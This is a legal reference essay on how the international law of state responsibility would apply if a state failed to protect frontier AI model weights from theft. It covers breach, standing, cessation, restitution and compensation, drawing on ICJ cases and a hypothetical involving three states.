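# Remedies and forums when a state fails to secure AI model weights

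## What counts as a breach, and which duties exist today

The international law of state responsibility determines whether a government that breaks an international obligation must pay, who may take it to court, and what other governments may do if it refuses. This reference applies that law to a possible duty to protect the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft, which several researchers want to write into an international agreement. The subject is still partly hypothetical because, as of December 2026, no state appears to have accepted the duty in a binding treaty. So far there are only political declarations that touch on theft and older, general rules about harm between states, which may or may not cover it.

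### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model, one near the limit of current capability, has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Stored at two bytes each, a trillion weights make a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer. Customers normally reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these controls applies to a stolen copy, and its holder can retrain the model to remove its learned refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Because the developer still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft for some time. A government can,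 at least in principle, seize stolen uranium and send it back, but if a thief returns a drive of stolen weights and promises to delete any other copies, nobody can check that they did.

### The duty and the consequences of breaking it

International lawyers distinguish the rule that sets a duty from the rules on what follows when a state breaks it. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules on consequences in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, the unwritten law that forms from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it already has. The Articles themselves contain no duty to secure anything, so anyone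 who invokes them over stolen weights must first find a duty to secure weights elsewhere.

Attribution also limits the claim, because a private laboratory's carelessness is not ordinarily the conduct of the state where it is located. A complaint against the host state (the state that owes the duty for a given developer or data centre) therefore has to concern what its government did or failed to do, such as writing no security rules or ignoring a warning.

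A duty to secure model weights would most likely be one of due diligence, requiring a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent a result. The state would breach it by failing to make those efforts, not merely because the result occurred. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted the duty to prevent genocide this way in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on a shared river, the court added that a state must both adopt appropriate rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private operators. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that the required standard of diligence rises with the risk of the activity and can change with new technical knowledge.

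The theft of model weights does not by itself prove a breach, because the likeliest thief is highly capable. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) catalogued 38 ways of attacking a developer and sorted defences into five levels. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but the team expected that reaching it would take years of further investment. If a leading intelligence service can defeat the best defences that anyone now has, its success gives a tribunal very little evidence about whether the host state was lax.

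Whether lax security is a breach when nothing has been stolen depends on how the duty is drafted. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty only when the event occurs. A government that had promised only to prevent theft could therefore neglect security at its laboratories for years without being in breach, as long as no theft occurred. If it had instead promised specific measures, such as closing every audit finding within ninety days, it would be in breach on the ninety-first day if a finding was still open, even without a theft. Other parties could then complain early enough that the complaint might help prevent one.

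### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal rules. State A hosts a leading AI laboratory. Auditors report two weaknesses in the laboratory's security to A's government, which ignores both. The intelligence service of state C then copies a frontier model from the laboratory. The weights spread beyond C, and criminals use them against state B. B spends $400 million on repairs and $1.1 billion on precautions against further attacks. It also claims $20 billion for a strategic lead it says it has lost, bringing its total claim to $21.5 billion.

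The two findings are the strongest part of B's case on breach. In the 1980 *Tehran Hostages* judgment, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy from the militants who overran it, because the Iranian authorities knew of their duty and of the danger, had the means to act, and did nothing. B would argue that A likewise knew and could have acted. A would presumably reply that C's service would have found another way in. That may be true, but it is mainly an argument about causation and compensation, and it does not excuse A's inaction. C's own conduct is a separate matter, complicated by the fact that international law has no general prohibition on espionage.

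### Three possible sources of a duty

Whether A has broken the law depends on the source of its duty, which also determines what B may do next. Reparation is what a responsible state owes for the injury it caused, in the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction (an apology, for example). A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that an injured state may take, within limits, to make the responsible state comply. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending voluntary aid, and requires no prior breach.

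| Source of A's duty | What a breach opens to B |
|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Reparation; any court or compliance body for which the treaty provides; suspension of the treaty if the breach is material, meaning that it goes to a provision essential to the treaty's purpose; countermeasures; retorsion |
| Customary law on harm to other states | Reparation, countermeasures and retorsion, but no treaty body, and a court only if A has accepted its jurisdiction in some other way |
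| Political commitment | Retorsion only |

In nuclear law, the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material binds each party to set up and maintain a regime that protects such material against theft. AI law places no comparable duty on states. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest in form because it binds the states that ratify it, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mentions security only as something that national measures on reliability could include, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattack, but that duty falls on companies, which answer for breaches to the European Commission rather than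 to state B.

Customary law is more contested. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged farmland in the United States. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. B could try to rely on both cases, but neither fits well. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and nothing physical travels from A's laboratory to B's hospitals or banks. *Corfu Channel* concerned mines in Albanian waters, of which Albania must have known. Here, the theft took place in A's territory, but the criminals may be attacking B from anywhere.

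Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it does. The United States and the United Kingdom told the United Nations in 2021 that they did not see enough state practice to support a binding rule. Because the United States hosts many of the leading developers, its doubts matter more here than a single state's usually would. Under present law, B would probably have only an arguable customary claim.

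A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding, and a government that breaks it incurs no legal responsibility. B may respond with retorsion, which it could have done anyway. The commitment can still matter in a legal dispute, because if A has publicly acknowledged that stolen AI technology could endanger others, it will find it harder to argue before a tribunal that it did not foresee the risk. A document with a modest title can also be binding if the government meant to bind itself. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the ICJ held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop atmospheric testing. The recent declarations therefore need to be read closely for signs that governments meant to bind themselves.

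### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All take part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Tulsa Today printed the declaration's full text with a note from the US State Department. The text uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

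The text mentions theft once, in a definition. The signatories declare a common understanding that certain foundations of their economies need protection, and they describe two. One is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and communications networks. The other is sensitive technologies, which covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and components "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. The definition doesn't name model weights, but they fit easily under "software" or "knowledge", and a rival intelligence service copying a frontier model is surely close to what the drafters had in mind.

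But the definition has no obligation attached to it. The text ends with the signatories affirming that safeguarding these things is "a shared endeavor". No government undertakes to adopt a security standard, inspect a laboratory or report a loss. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports the signatories as saying they will work together to stop theft and smuggling, but that goes further than the text they signed. The parent text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, is no firmer. Its signatories list frontier foundation models among the technologies on which they want to partner, but they speak only of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on protection, which leaves each government with the rules it already had.

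The Declaration's signatories also resolve to set up working groups. In its note, the State Department proposes five, on pro-innovation policy frameworks; adoption of AI in key sectors; supply chain cooperation; "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs; and AI security and resilience. If these governments ever agree on a common standard for guarding weights, the security and resilience group is the obvious place to work it out, though the note does not give it that task.

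The Declaration has no clause on disputes, compliance or sanctions, and its signatories call themselves participants, not parties. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes the wider Pax Silica initiative as a non-binding political declaration and contrasts it with NATO's mutual-defence treaty. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which otherwise defends the initiative, reports that critics commonly object to its being non-binding. If state A in the hypothetical case had signed only this Declaration, B could exclude A from joint projects or stop sharing intelligence with it, but could not claim compensation under the text.

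Others may have signed since the first ten, but there is no confirmed report that they have. The Turkish broadcaster Anews, citing a US official's interview with the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week after the first ten. The Standard's editorial, published after that month's summit in Shenzhen, still refers to ten signatories.

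China is not part of the group. Asked about the Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA. Some signatories seem anxious to stay on good terms with China. Australia agreed to its own AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing, The Standard reports.

### The United States and China

The United States and China are the most important countries for a weight-security duty to cover, both as hosts of frontier developers and as possible thieves. Their governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November then-President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides do not appear to have published anything on the security of weights, then or since.

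At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which defines an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

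The channel is the item most relevant to stolen weights. A government that learned of a theft could use it to warn the other before anyone used the model in an attack, and in the hypothetical case an early warning from A might have spared B some of its $400 million in repairs. But the channel was not working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that officials still depended on direct contacts between senior figures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the next talks to make progress on a direct alert line and sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

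Those talks took place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where the two presidents met on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks include that understanding.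 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work in practice. It remains unclear whether the two sides held the formal session of the dialogue that they had promised for November.

The announced guardrails have very little legal force. An oral understanding can bind two states if they intend it to, but nobody has yet drafted these guardrails, so they contain no conduct that a state could fail to perform. They may be an early stage of something firmer, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reports that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump's remarks after the September summit suggest that a duty with inspections is far off, however. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*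 (CBS News) quotes him telling reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". A government that hesitates to share its technology will not easily let a rival's inspectors examine how it guards that technology.

### What proposed treaties would add

The proposal with the clearest security provision is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing earlier ideas. States would agree on a threshold of computing power above which developing a model requires close oversight. Above it, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, governance and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

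An information security audit would provide a standard for measuring a laboratory and a dated record of where it fell short, both of which the political texts lack. The power to pause training is of limited use against theft, because pausing doesn't make existing weights any harder to steal. A full weight-security duty would also have to require the host state to ensure that developers correct what the auditors find.

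The best-known draft of a stricter treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its central obligations cap the scale of AI training, require monitoring of AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and it has its own enforcement clauses. None of these obligations requires states to secure model weights. C's service trains nothing when it copies a finished model, so the training cap would not cover the theft, although chip monitoring might expose a thief who needed a large data centre to run the model. The omission is understandable because the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous models from being created, but it would leave existing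 models under whatever protection each state chose to give them.

Under either approach, state B would still have difficulty learning of the two audit findings. Security audits are confidential because a list of a laboratory's weaknesses would help the next thief. If the reports go only to A's government, B knows that the weights leaked but not that anyone had warned A. B then has little evidence besides the theft, which does not prove a breach on its own. A treaty would have to ensure that someone other than A receives the findings, or at least learns that A had left them unresolved.

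## Who may claim, and what the host state must do besides pay

State B, which the criminals attacked, is the obvious claimant against A. But the criminals could have chosen another target, and a weight-security treaty might have dozens of parties that lost nothing when the weights leaked. Articles 42 and 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility determine which of these states may bring a claim and what they may ask for. Both articles apply only if there is a binding duty.

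Under the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the Articles, a state makes a claim when it demands compensation, files a case or takes countermeasures, and it needs a legal entitlement to do any of these. Any state may protest about a breach, or remind another state of its obligations, without showing that the matter concerns it.

### Injured states

An injured state may use every remedy in the Articles. B would clearly be an injured state if A owed the duty to B individually, as under a treaty between the two. If the United States and China signed such a treaty, either could claim as soon as the other broke it, without showing that anyone had used the stolen weights, because material damage is not a general condition for reparation. A treaty with many parties can also contain duties that one party owes to another individually. The International Law Commission gives the example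 of a host country's duty to protect an embassy, which it owes to the state that sent the diplomats. A weight-security treaty might likewise require a party that discovers a theft to warn any state it knows to be a target. If A then learned that criminals were preparing to attack B and failed to warn it, B would be individually injured.

A would, however, owe most of its security duties under the treaty to all the parties. A single party then counts as injured only if the breach "specially affects" it. The International Law Commission gives the example of pollution of the high seas: every party has an interest in clean oceans, but coastal states suffer particular harm when their beaches are fouled and their fisheries closed. There is no fixed threshold, but the effect must set the claimant apart from the other states to which A owes the duty. B's $400 million in repairs should easily set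 it apart. Its $1.1 billion in precautions would be weaker support for its claim if every party took similar precautions after the leak. State D, a treaty party that the criminals did not attack, could not claim on this ground however worried it was.

D might still be injured if each party performs the duty only because the others do. Disarmament is the usual example, because a state that gives up weapons on the understanding that its rivals will do the same is worse off as soon as one of them cheats, even if nobody attacks it. Under Article 42 the breach must radically change the position of all the other parties, and the International Law Commission wanted to keep this category narrow.

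A treaty that only required each party to guard its own models would probably fall outside it, because D still has good reason to guard its laboratories when A neglects its own. D's case is stronger if the treaty also limits how capable a model the parties may build, as MIRI's draft in effect does by capping training. The parties would then be holding back on the assumption that nobody else could get a more capable model, and the leak of an existing model above the limit would undermine their reason for holding back. Even then, one unresolved audit finding would hardly be enough, though the loss of the most capable model to a state outside the treaty might be.

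If the breach injures several states, each may claim separately under Article 46, though the International Law Commission expects them to coordinate so that A doesn't pay twice for the same loss. A also can't tell the injured states to pursue C instead. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the British ships.

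### The developer's own loss

The developer will usually suffer the largest commercial loss, but in the hypothetical case it is a company of state A, the defendant. Governments bring international claims on behalf of their own nationals, and A cannot bring one against itself, so the international case does not cover the developer's loss. The developer may be able to sue A in A's own courts, if A's law allows that.

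B could not recover this loss by claiming on behalf of its own investors either. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, because the right to claim for harm to the company belonged to Canada. A might prefer to claim against C, but international law has no general prohibition on espionage, so A would struggle to name a rule that C had broken.

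The position changes if the developer comes from B and keeps its weights in a data centre in A. This could realistically arise, since American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf. B may then take up the company's claim if, as Article 44 requires, the company has B's nationality and has first tried any effective remedy that A's courts offer. An investment treaty between A and B might also let the company claim in its own name, but the Articles leave that to the treaty.

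### Claims by states that are not injured

Under Article 48, D may claim even if it was not injured, provided that it belongs to the group of states to which A owed the duty and that the group established the duty to protect a collective interest. The International Law Commission gives regional treaties on nuclear-free zones and human rights as examples. A multilateral weight-security treaty would qualify if its main purpose were to protect all the parties from the misuse of stolen models. Stating that purpose in the text would be wise, since A could otherwise argue that the treaty was only a set of promises between pairs of states.

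Article 48 also lets any state claim over breaches of duties owed to the international community as a whole, such as the prohibitions of genocide and aggression, but a duty to secure model weights is far from having that status.

D may ask a court to declare A in breach, and may demand that A end the breach and give assurances that it will not repeat it. D may also demand reparation, but only in the interest of B or whoever else the duty was meant to benefit. The International Law Commission acknowledged that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond settled law. This division between claimants predates the Articles. When Germany refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, four states sued before the ICJ's predecessor. Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, sought only a declaration. France claimed damages for the French company that had borne the loss,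 and the court awarded those damages in 1923.

In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the ICJ accepted that any party to the Convention against Torture could hold another party to its duties, and ordered Senegal to prosecute Chad's former president Hissène Habré or extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

A claim by an uninjured state could be useful in a case about weights because the injured state may not want to claim. If B, the injured state, relies on A's laboratories for access to frontier models, or on A's army for its defence, it has good reason not to claim. D, an uninjured party to the treaty, may have less to lose, although most of the treaty's parties could easily depend on A in the same ways.

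### The climate opinion of July 2025

The most important recent authority on shared duties is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly requested at Vanuatu's initiative. The American Society of International Law counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. It does not bind states, as Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) point out in *ICJ*, but later courts will find it hard to ignore.

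The court held that states owe the international community as a whole their duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. These include the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The court also treated the duties in the main climate treaties as owed to all the parties. An uninjured state may therefore seek an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition, but not reparation for itself, as the law firm Withers explains in *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change* (2025). The court's position follows Article 48 closely and gives it more weight than it had in 2001.

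The International Court of Justice added that the rules of responsibility do not vary with the category or status of the injured state. Applied to weights, this means that B needs no AI industry of its own to claim, and that a great power's claim is no better than a small state's. The court listed the remedies already in the Articles but did not say what any particular government owed.

Whether the reasoning applies depends on the source of A's duty. It applies well if the source is a treaty. The court found that all parties to the climate treaties shared the interest those treaties protect, and concluded that each could complain. A treaty against the spread of stolen frontier models could similarly protect a shared interest, particularly as nobody can predict which party a thief will attack.

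It carries over badly to customary law. In the opinion, the court had to say who could invoke a well-established duty to prevent environmental harm. Governments still disagree about whether a duty to secure weights exists at all, and an opinion about who may complain doesn't settle that. Every state also shares the atmosphere, and almost every government has joined a treaty that calls climate change a common concern of humankind. Governments have made no comparable statement about model weights. Some would presumably be glad to have a rival's model, so it is harder to argue that all states share an interest in keeping it secure than that they share an interest in a stable climate.

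### Ending the breach

A's first obligation to the claimant is cessation. Under Article 30, a state must stop a continuing breach, and when the breach is an omission, stopping it can require the state to act. If the treaty gave A ninety days to have audit findings closed, A remains in breach after that deadline until the laboratory's two weaknesses are fixed. A's government would therefore have to order the repairs and perhaps, if they took months, have the affected servers disconnected in the meantime.

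A has few grounds for refusing to do this. The International Law Commission notes that cessation, unlike restitution, has no proportionality limit, so A cannot refuse merely because the work would cost more than it is worth to B. Under Article 32, A cannot plead that its own law gives it no power over a private company. Paying B compensation would not entitle A to leave the weaknesses open, because under Article 29 the original duty continues.

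Cessation is much less useful if A promised only to prevent theft. Under Article 14, as it appears in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts only as long as the event. A theft of weights is arguably over once the last part of the file leaves the developer's network, even though the copies keep circulating. B would therefore have no continuing breach to end unless the intruders were still inside the network or thefts kept recurring.

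The duty must also still be in force. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but brought them home early. New Zealand asked for their return. An arbitral tribunal held in 1990, after the three years had passed, that France no longer had a breach to cease. Similarly, if a treaty protected a model's weights only until the developer retired the model, a tribunal could not order the host state to cease a breach after that date, even though a stolen copy could remain dangerous.

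### Assurances against another theft

Even after A has closed both findings, B may doubt that A will act on the next two. Article 30 therefore also requires assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, "if circumstances so require". An assurance is usually a promise, while a guarantee involves a preventive measure. In the mid-1960s, after repeated demonstrations against the US embassy in Moscow, President Lyndon Johnson said that regrets and compensation were no substitute for adequate protection. His complaint resembles B's because the Soviet government's failure was that it did not hold back demonstrators who were not acting as part of the government.

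The leading judgment is *LaGrand* (2001). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate, and executed both in 1999. The United States admitted the breach and apologised, but Germany also wanted assurances that the breach would not happen again. The United States replied that no court had ever required such assurances and that it had in any case taken extensive steps to make officials comply.

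The ICJ held that its jurisdiction over the dispute extended to remedies. It found that an apology was not enough where a foreigner had faced long detention or a severe sentence. However, it accepted that the American commitment to carry out those steps met Germany's request for a general assurance. If the United States failed again in a case of that gravity, it would have to review the conviction and sentence, by means it chose. The International Law Commission observes that the court never explained the legal basis for assurances.

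B could cite *LaGrand* to argue that a tribunal may expect more than an apology when the consequences are grave. A could cite it to argue that a credible programme of its own may be enough, and that it may choose the means. A could also quote the court's remark that a state may not be in a position to give a firm guarantee. This applies to weights because a government cannot guarantee that no theft will succeed, though it can guarantee a check of the laboratory's defences every six months.

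The guarantee could take the form of regular audits by a body independent of the developer, or a law requiring the developer to fix the problems that audits find. Inspections by B would be more convincing but are much less likely. In *Trail Smelter*, the tribunal did impose technical measures, setting out a detailed operating regime to prevent further damage from the smelter's fumes. But Canada and the United States had expressly asked it to decide what regime the smelter should follow, and A would probably not agree to a similar request about its leading laboratory.

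The events after *LaGrand* are discouraging for anyone relying on a state's promise. In *Avena* (2004), the ICJ found similar failures in the cases of 51 Mexican nationals and ordered the United States to provide review. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, without the review. Although internal law did not excuse the United States internationally, it determined whether Medellín received the review. A federal state that promised tighter security at its laboratories could face the same problem if its legislature refused to pass the necessary law.

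### Restitution when the copies are gone

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. A cannot do that once C and an unknown number of criminals hold copies of the weights, and Article 35 does not require restitution that is materially impossible.

A is excused only from what is impossible. The International Law Commission stresses that practical, legal or political difficulties do not amount to impossibility and that the state may have to make special efforts. A could still seize copies on servers in its own territory, require hosting companies to take down services that run the stolen model, and prosecute the people who operate them. It could ask other governments to do the same. If the thief also took passwords or signing keys, A could make sure that the developer revoked them, which would fully restore that part of the earlier situation. A might also give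 B the developer's knowledge of how to recognise the model's output or exploit its weak points. This is closer to help with defence than to strict restitution, but the commentary defines restitution broadly enough that it arguably qualifies.

A could resist measures whose burden was out of all proportion to their benefit, such as searching every data centre in the country for one file. It might also have to consider the rights of third parties. In *Forests of Central Rhodopia*, an arbitrator denied the return of forests partly because others had since acquired rights in them. A company that innocently bought a service built on the stolen weights might deserve similar protection, but a criminal who knows they are stolen does not.

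The value of these measures depends on how far the weights have spread. Seizing two copies could prevent real harm if three criminal groups hold the weights, but A's efforts will achieve very little if someone has posted the file publicly. The climate opinion allows for similar partial repair, since a state that cannot undo its emissions may still have to rebuild damaged infrastructure or restore ecosystems. In most cases involving weights, compensation would have to cover most of what restitution cannot repair.

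### Satisfaction

Some injuries cannot be valued in money, such as the affront to a state when another breaches an obligation owed to it. For these, Article 37 provides satisfaction, which can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Satisfaction must be proportionate to the injury and must not humiliate the responsible state. The International Law Commission included these limits because powerful governments had abused the remedy. A court's declaration that a state acted unlawfully can also serve as satisfaction. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had swept the mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The ICJ declared that this violated Albanian sovereignty and held that the declaration was sufficient satisfaction.

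An apology from A would do little to protect B. But the International Law Commission also lists an inquiry into the causes of an accident as a form of satisfaction, citing the US Navy's investigation after an American submarine struck the Japanese fishing vessel *Ehime Maru* in 2001. An inquiry into the theft could uncover evidence of ignored warnings, which B otherwise lacks. Satisfaction could also include disciplinary action against the officials responsible.

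A will probably resist for the same reason, since an acknowledgement to B would help every other state with a claim. Governments often avoid the problem by paying *ex gratia* (without admitting responsibility), as the Soviet Union did when it paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. If A offered such a payment, B would have to decide whether it wanted the money or the admission more.

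### Giving notice and losing the claim

A is responsible from the moment of the breach, but B has to respond if it wants anything done. Article 43 requires a claimant to give notice, though not necessarily in writing, and D would have to do so too. B's notice may specify how A should end the breach and which form of reparation B prefers, but A has to do only what the law requires.

The ICJ has been lenient about the form in which a state raises a claim. Nauru became independent in 1968 and wanted Australia to pay for restoring land that phosphate mining had ruined. Its president wrote formally to Australia only in 1983, and Nauru did not sue until 1989. The court nevertheless allowed the case to proceed in a 1992 judgment, noting that Nauru's presidents had raised the matter earlier, once in a speech known from press reports.

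Giving notice may be more awkward in a case about stolen weights. B may have learned of the audit findings from its own spies in A, and a detailed claim could expose those spies. B could give notice in general terms and withhold the evidence, which would at least show that it had not given up its claim.

Under Article 45, B loses its claim if it waives it or if its conduct shows that it has accepted the lapse of the claim. A waiver must be clear but need not be explicit. In the *Russian Indemnity* case, Russia repeatedly asked Turkey for the principal of a debt without mentioning interest. After Turkey paid, the tribunal held that Russia had abandoned its claim to the interest. If B asked A only for its $400 million in repairs and took the money without reserving its other claims, A would cite that case. But a waiver is not valid if the other side obtained it by misrepresenting the facts.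 A settlement in which A assured B that it had received no warnings might therefore be invalid if the audit reports showed otherwise.

International law sets no general time limit on claims, and delay alone does not end one. The International Law Commission's test is whether the defendant could reasonably expect that the claimant had dropped the matter, or whether the delay has seriously disadvantaged the defendant. An umpire once admitted a claim 31 years after the damage because the claimant had given notice immediately. If B stays silent, a tribunal may not be as lenient. Companies often delete security logs after months, so A could argue that it had lost the records it needed to show what its government did about the two findings.

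## Compensation: causation and amounts

Suppose B has given notice in time and reserved all its claims. A cannot bring back the stolen copies, so B's main remedy is money, and B must put a figure on the losses from A's failure to act on two audit findings. B claims $21.5 billion. Under existing case law, it could hope to recover most of the $400 million it claims for repairs and part of the $1.1 billion for precautions. But it must first show that A's inaction caused its losses, so it might well get nothing.

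### What the law compensates

Under Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state owes full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act. Compensation under Article 36 covers any damage that a tribunal can value in money, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. Compensation is meant to make good the claimant's loss, not to punish, so A's gross negligence does not entitle B to more. B also cannot claim what C gained from the theft, such as $500 million in saved training costs, because B did not lose that amount.

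The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out two requirements for causation. The wrongful act must in fact have contributed to the loss, and the loss must not be too remote from it. The commission offers no formula for remoteness, and tribunals have variously asked whether a loss was direct, foreseeable or proximate. They may also consider whether the state meant to do harm, and whether the harm is of the kind the broken rule exists to prevent. B would rely on the last factor. Governments would adopt a weight-security duty largely to prevent thieves from misusing stolen models, so A could hardly call criminal misuse unexpected.

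Article 39 reduces the award if the claimant's own wilful or negligent conduct contributed to the damage. In *LaGrand*, the ICJ said it would have taken Germany's delay in suing into account if Germany had asked for money. B could similarly lose part of its $400 million if its hospitals had left a known software flaw open for a year. Under a related rule, B's response once the attacks begin could also reduce the award. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over Danube dams, the ICJ reasoned that a state cannot recover for damage it could have avoided by taking the necessary measures.

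### Why a failure to prevent harm is harder to price

If A's own agents had attacked B's hospitals, B could compare the hospitals' condition before and after the attack. Because A only failed to act, B has to show what would have happened if A had acted. This was fairly simple in *Corfu Channel*, since a timely warning would have let the British ships stop before they reached the mines. It is harder when an intelligence service steals model weights, because a service that is blocked from using one method will look for another.

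In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. Serbia had given those forces money and arms and had considerable influence over them, yet it did nothing to restrain them. The duty was one of due diligence, so the court could find a breach without proof that an attempt to restrain them would have succeeded.

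The court made compensation depend on whether the evidence showed, with sufficient certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done what the law required. It concluded that the evidence did not show this, and awarded Bosnia no compensation, only a declaration that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention.

A would cite this judgment. B could prove the breach with the audit findings and still fail to win compensation, because C's service may have had many ways to steal the weights. It is harder to show that diligence would have stopped a more capable thief, so a host state would be less likely to have to pay compensation for such a thief's work. Unfortunately, that would weaken its incentive to guard against the most dangerous thieves.

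### Congo v. Uganda

The ICJ limited its reasoning in the Bosnian case to the Genocide Convention, which left it free to take a different approach elsewhere. It did so in a dispute over the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2005 it held that Uganda had unlawfully invaded and plundered parts of the country between 1998 and 2003. The two governments could not agree on compensation, so the court set the amount in *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022).

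Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in north-eastern Congo, and as the occupying power it had a duty to prevent abuses there by others, including rebels acting independently. Uganda relied on the Bosnian case to argue that Congo had to prove the abuses would not have happened if Uganda had done its duty. The court rejected the comparison because the Bosnian case did not involve an occupation. It reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda owed reparation for injuries in Ituri unless it could show that its failure had not caused them. Outside Ituri the ordinary rule applied, and Congo had to prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Uganda's wrongful acts and the injury.

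B would argue that a tribunal should treat A as the court treated Uganda in Ituri, because A controls the territory where the laboratory stands and can obtain the records that show how C got in. The comparison is strained, however, because the court relied on the occupation itself and because the harm took place in territory that Uganda controlled, whereas A has no control over B's hospitals.

B might still get some help with its evidence. The International Court of Justice repeated that it applies the burden of proof flexibly when the defendant is better placed to establish the facts, and that a state without access to direct proof may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It also said it cannot presume that missing evidence would have supported the claimant. If A withholds the laboratory's logs, B would therefore have to supply other evidence from which a tribunal might infer that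 C used the two known weaknesses.

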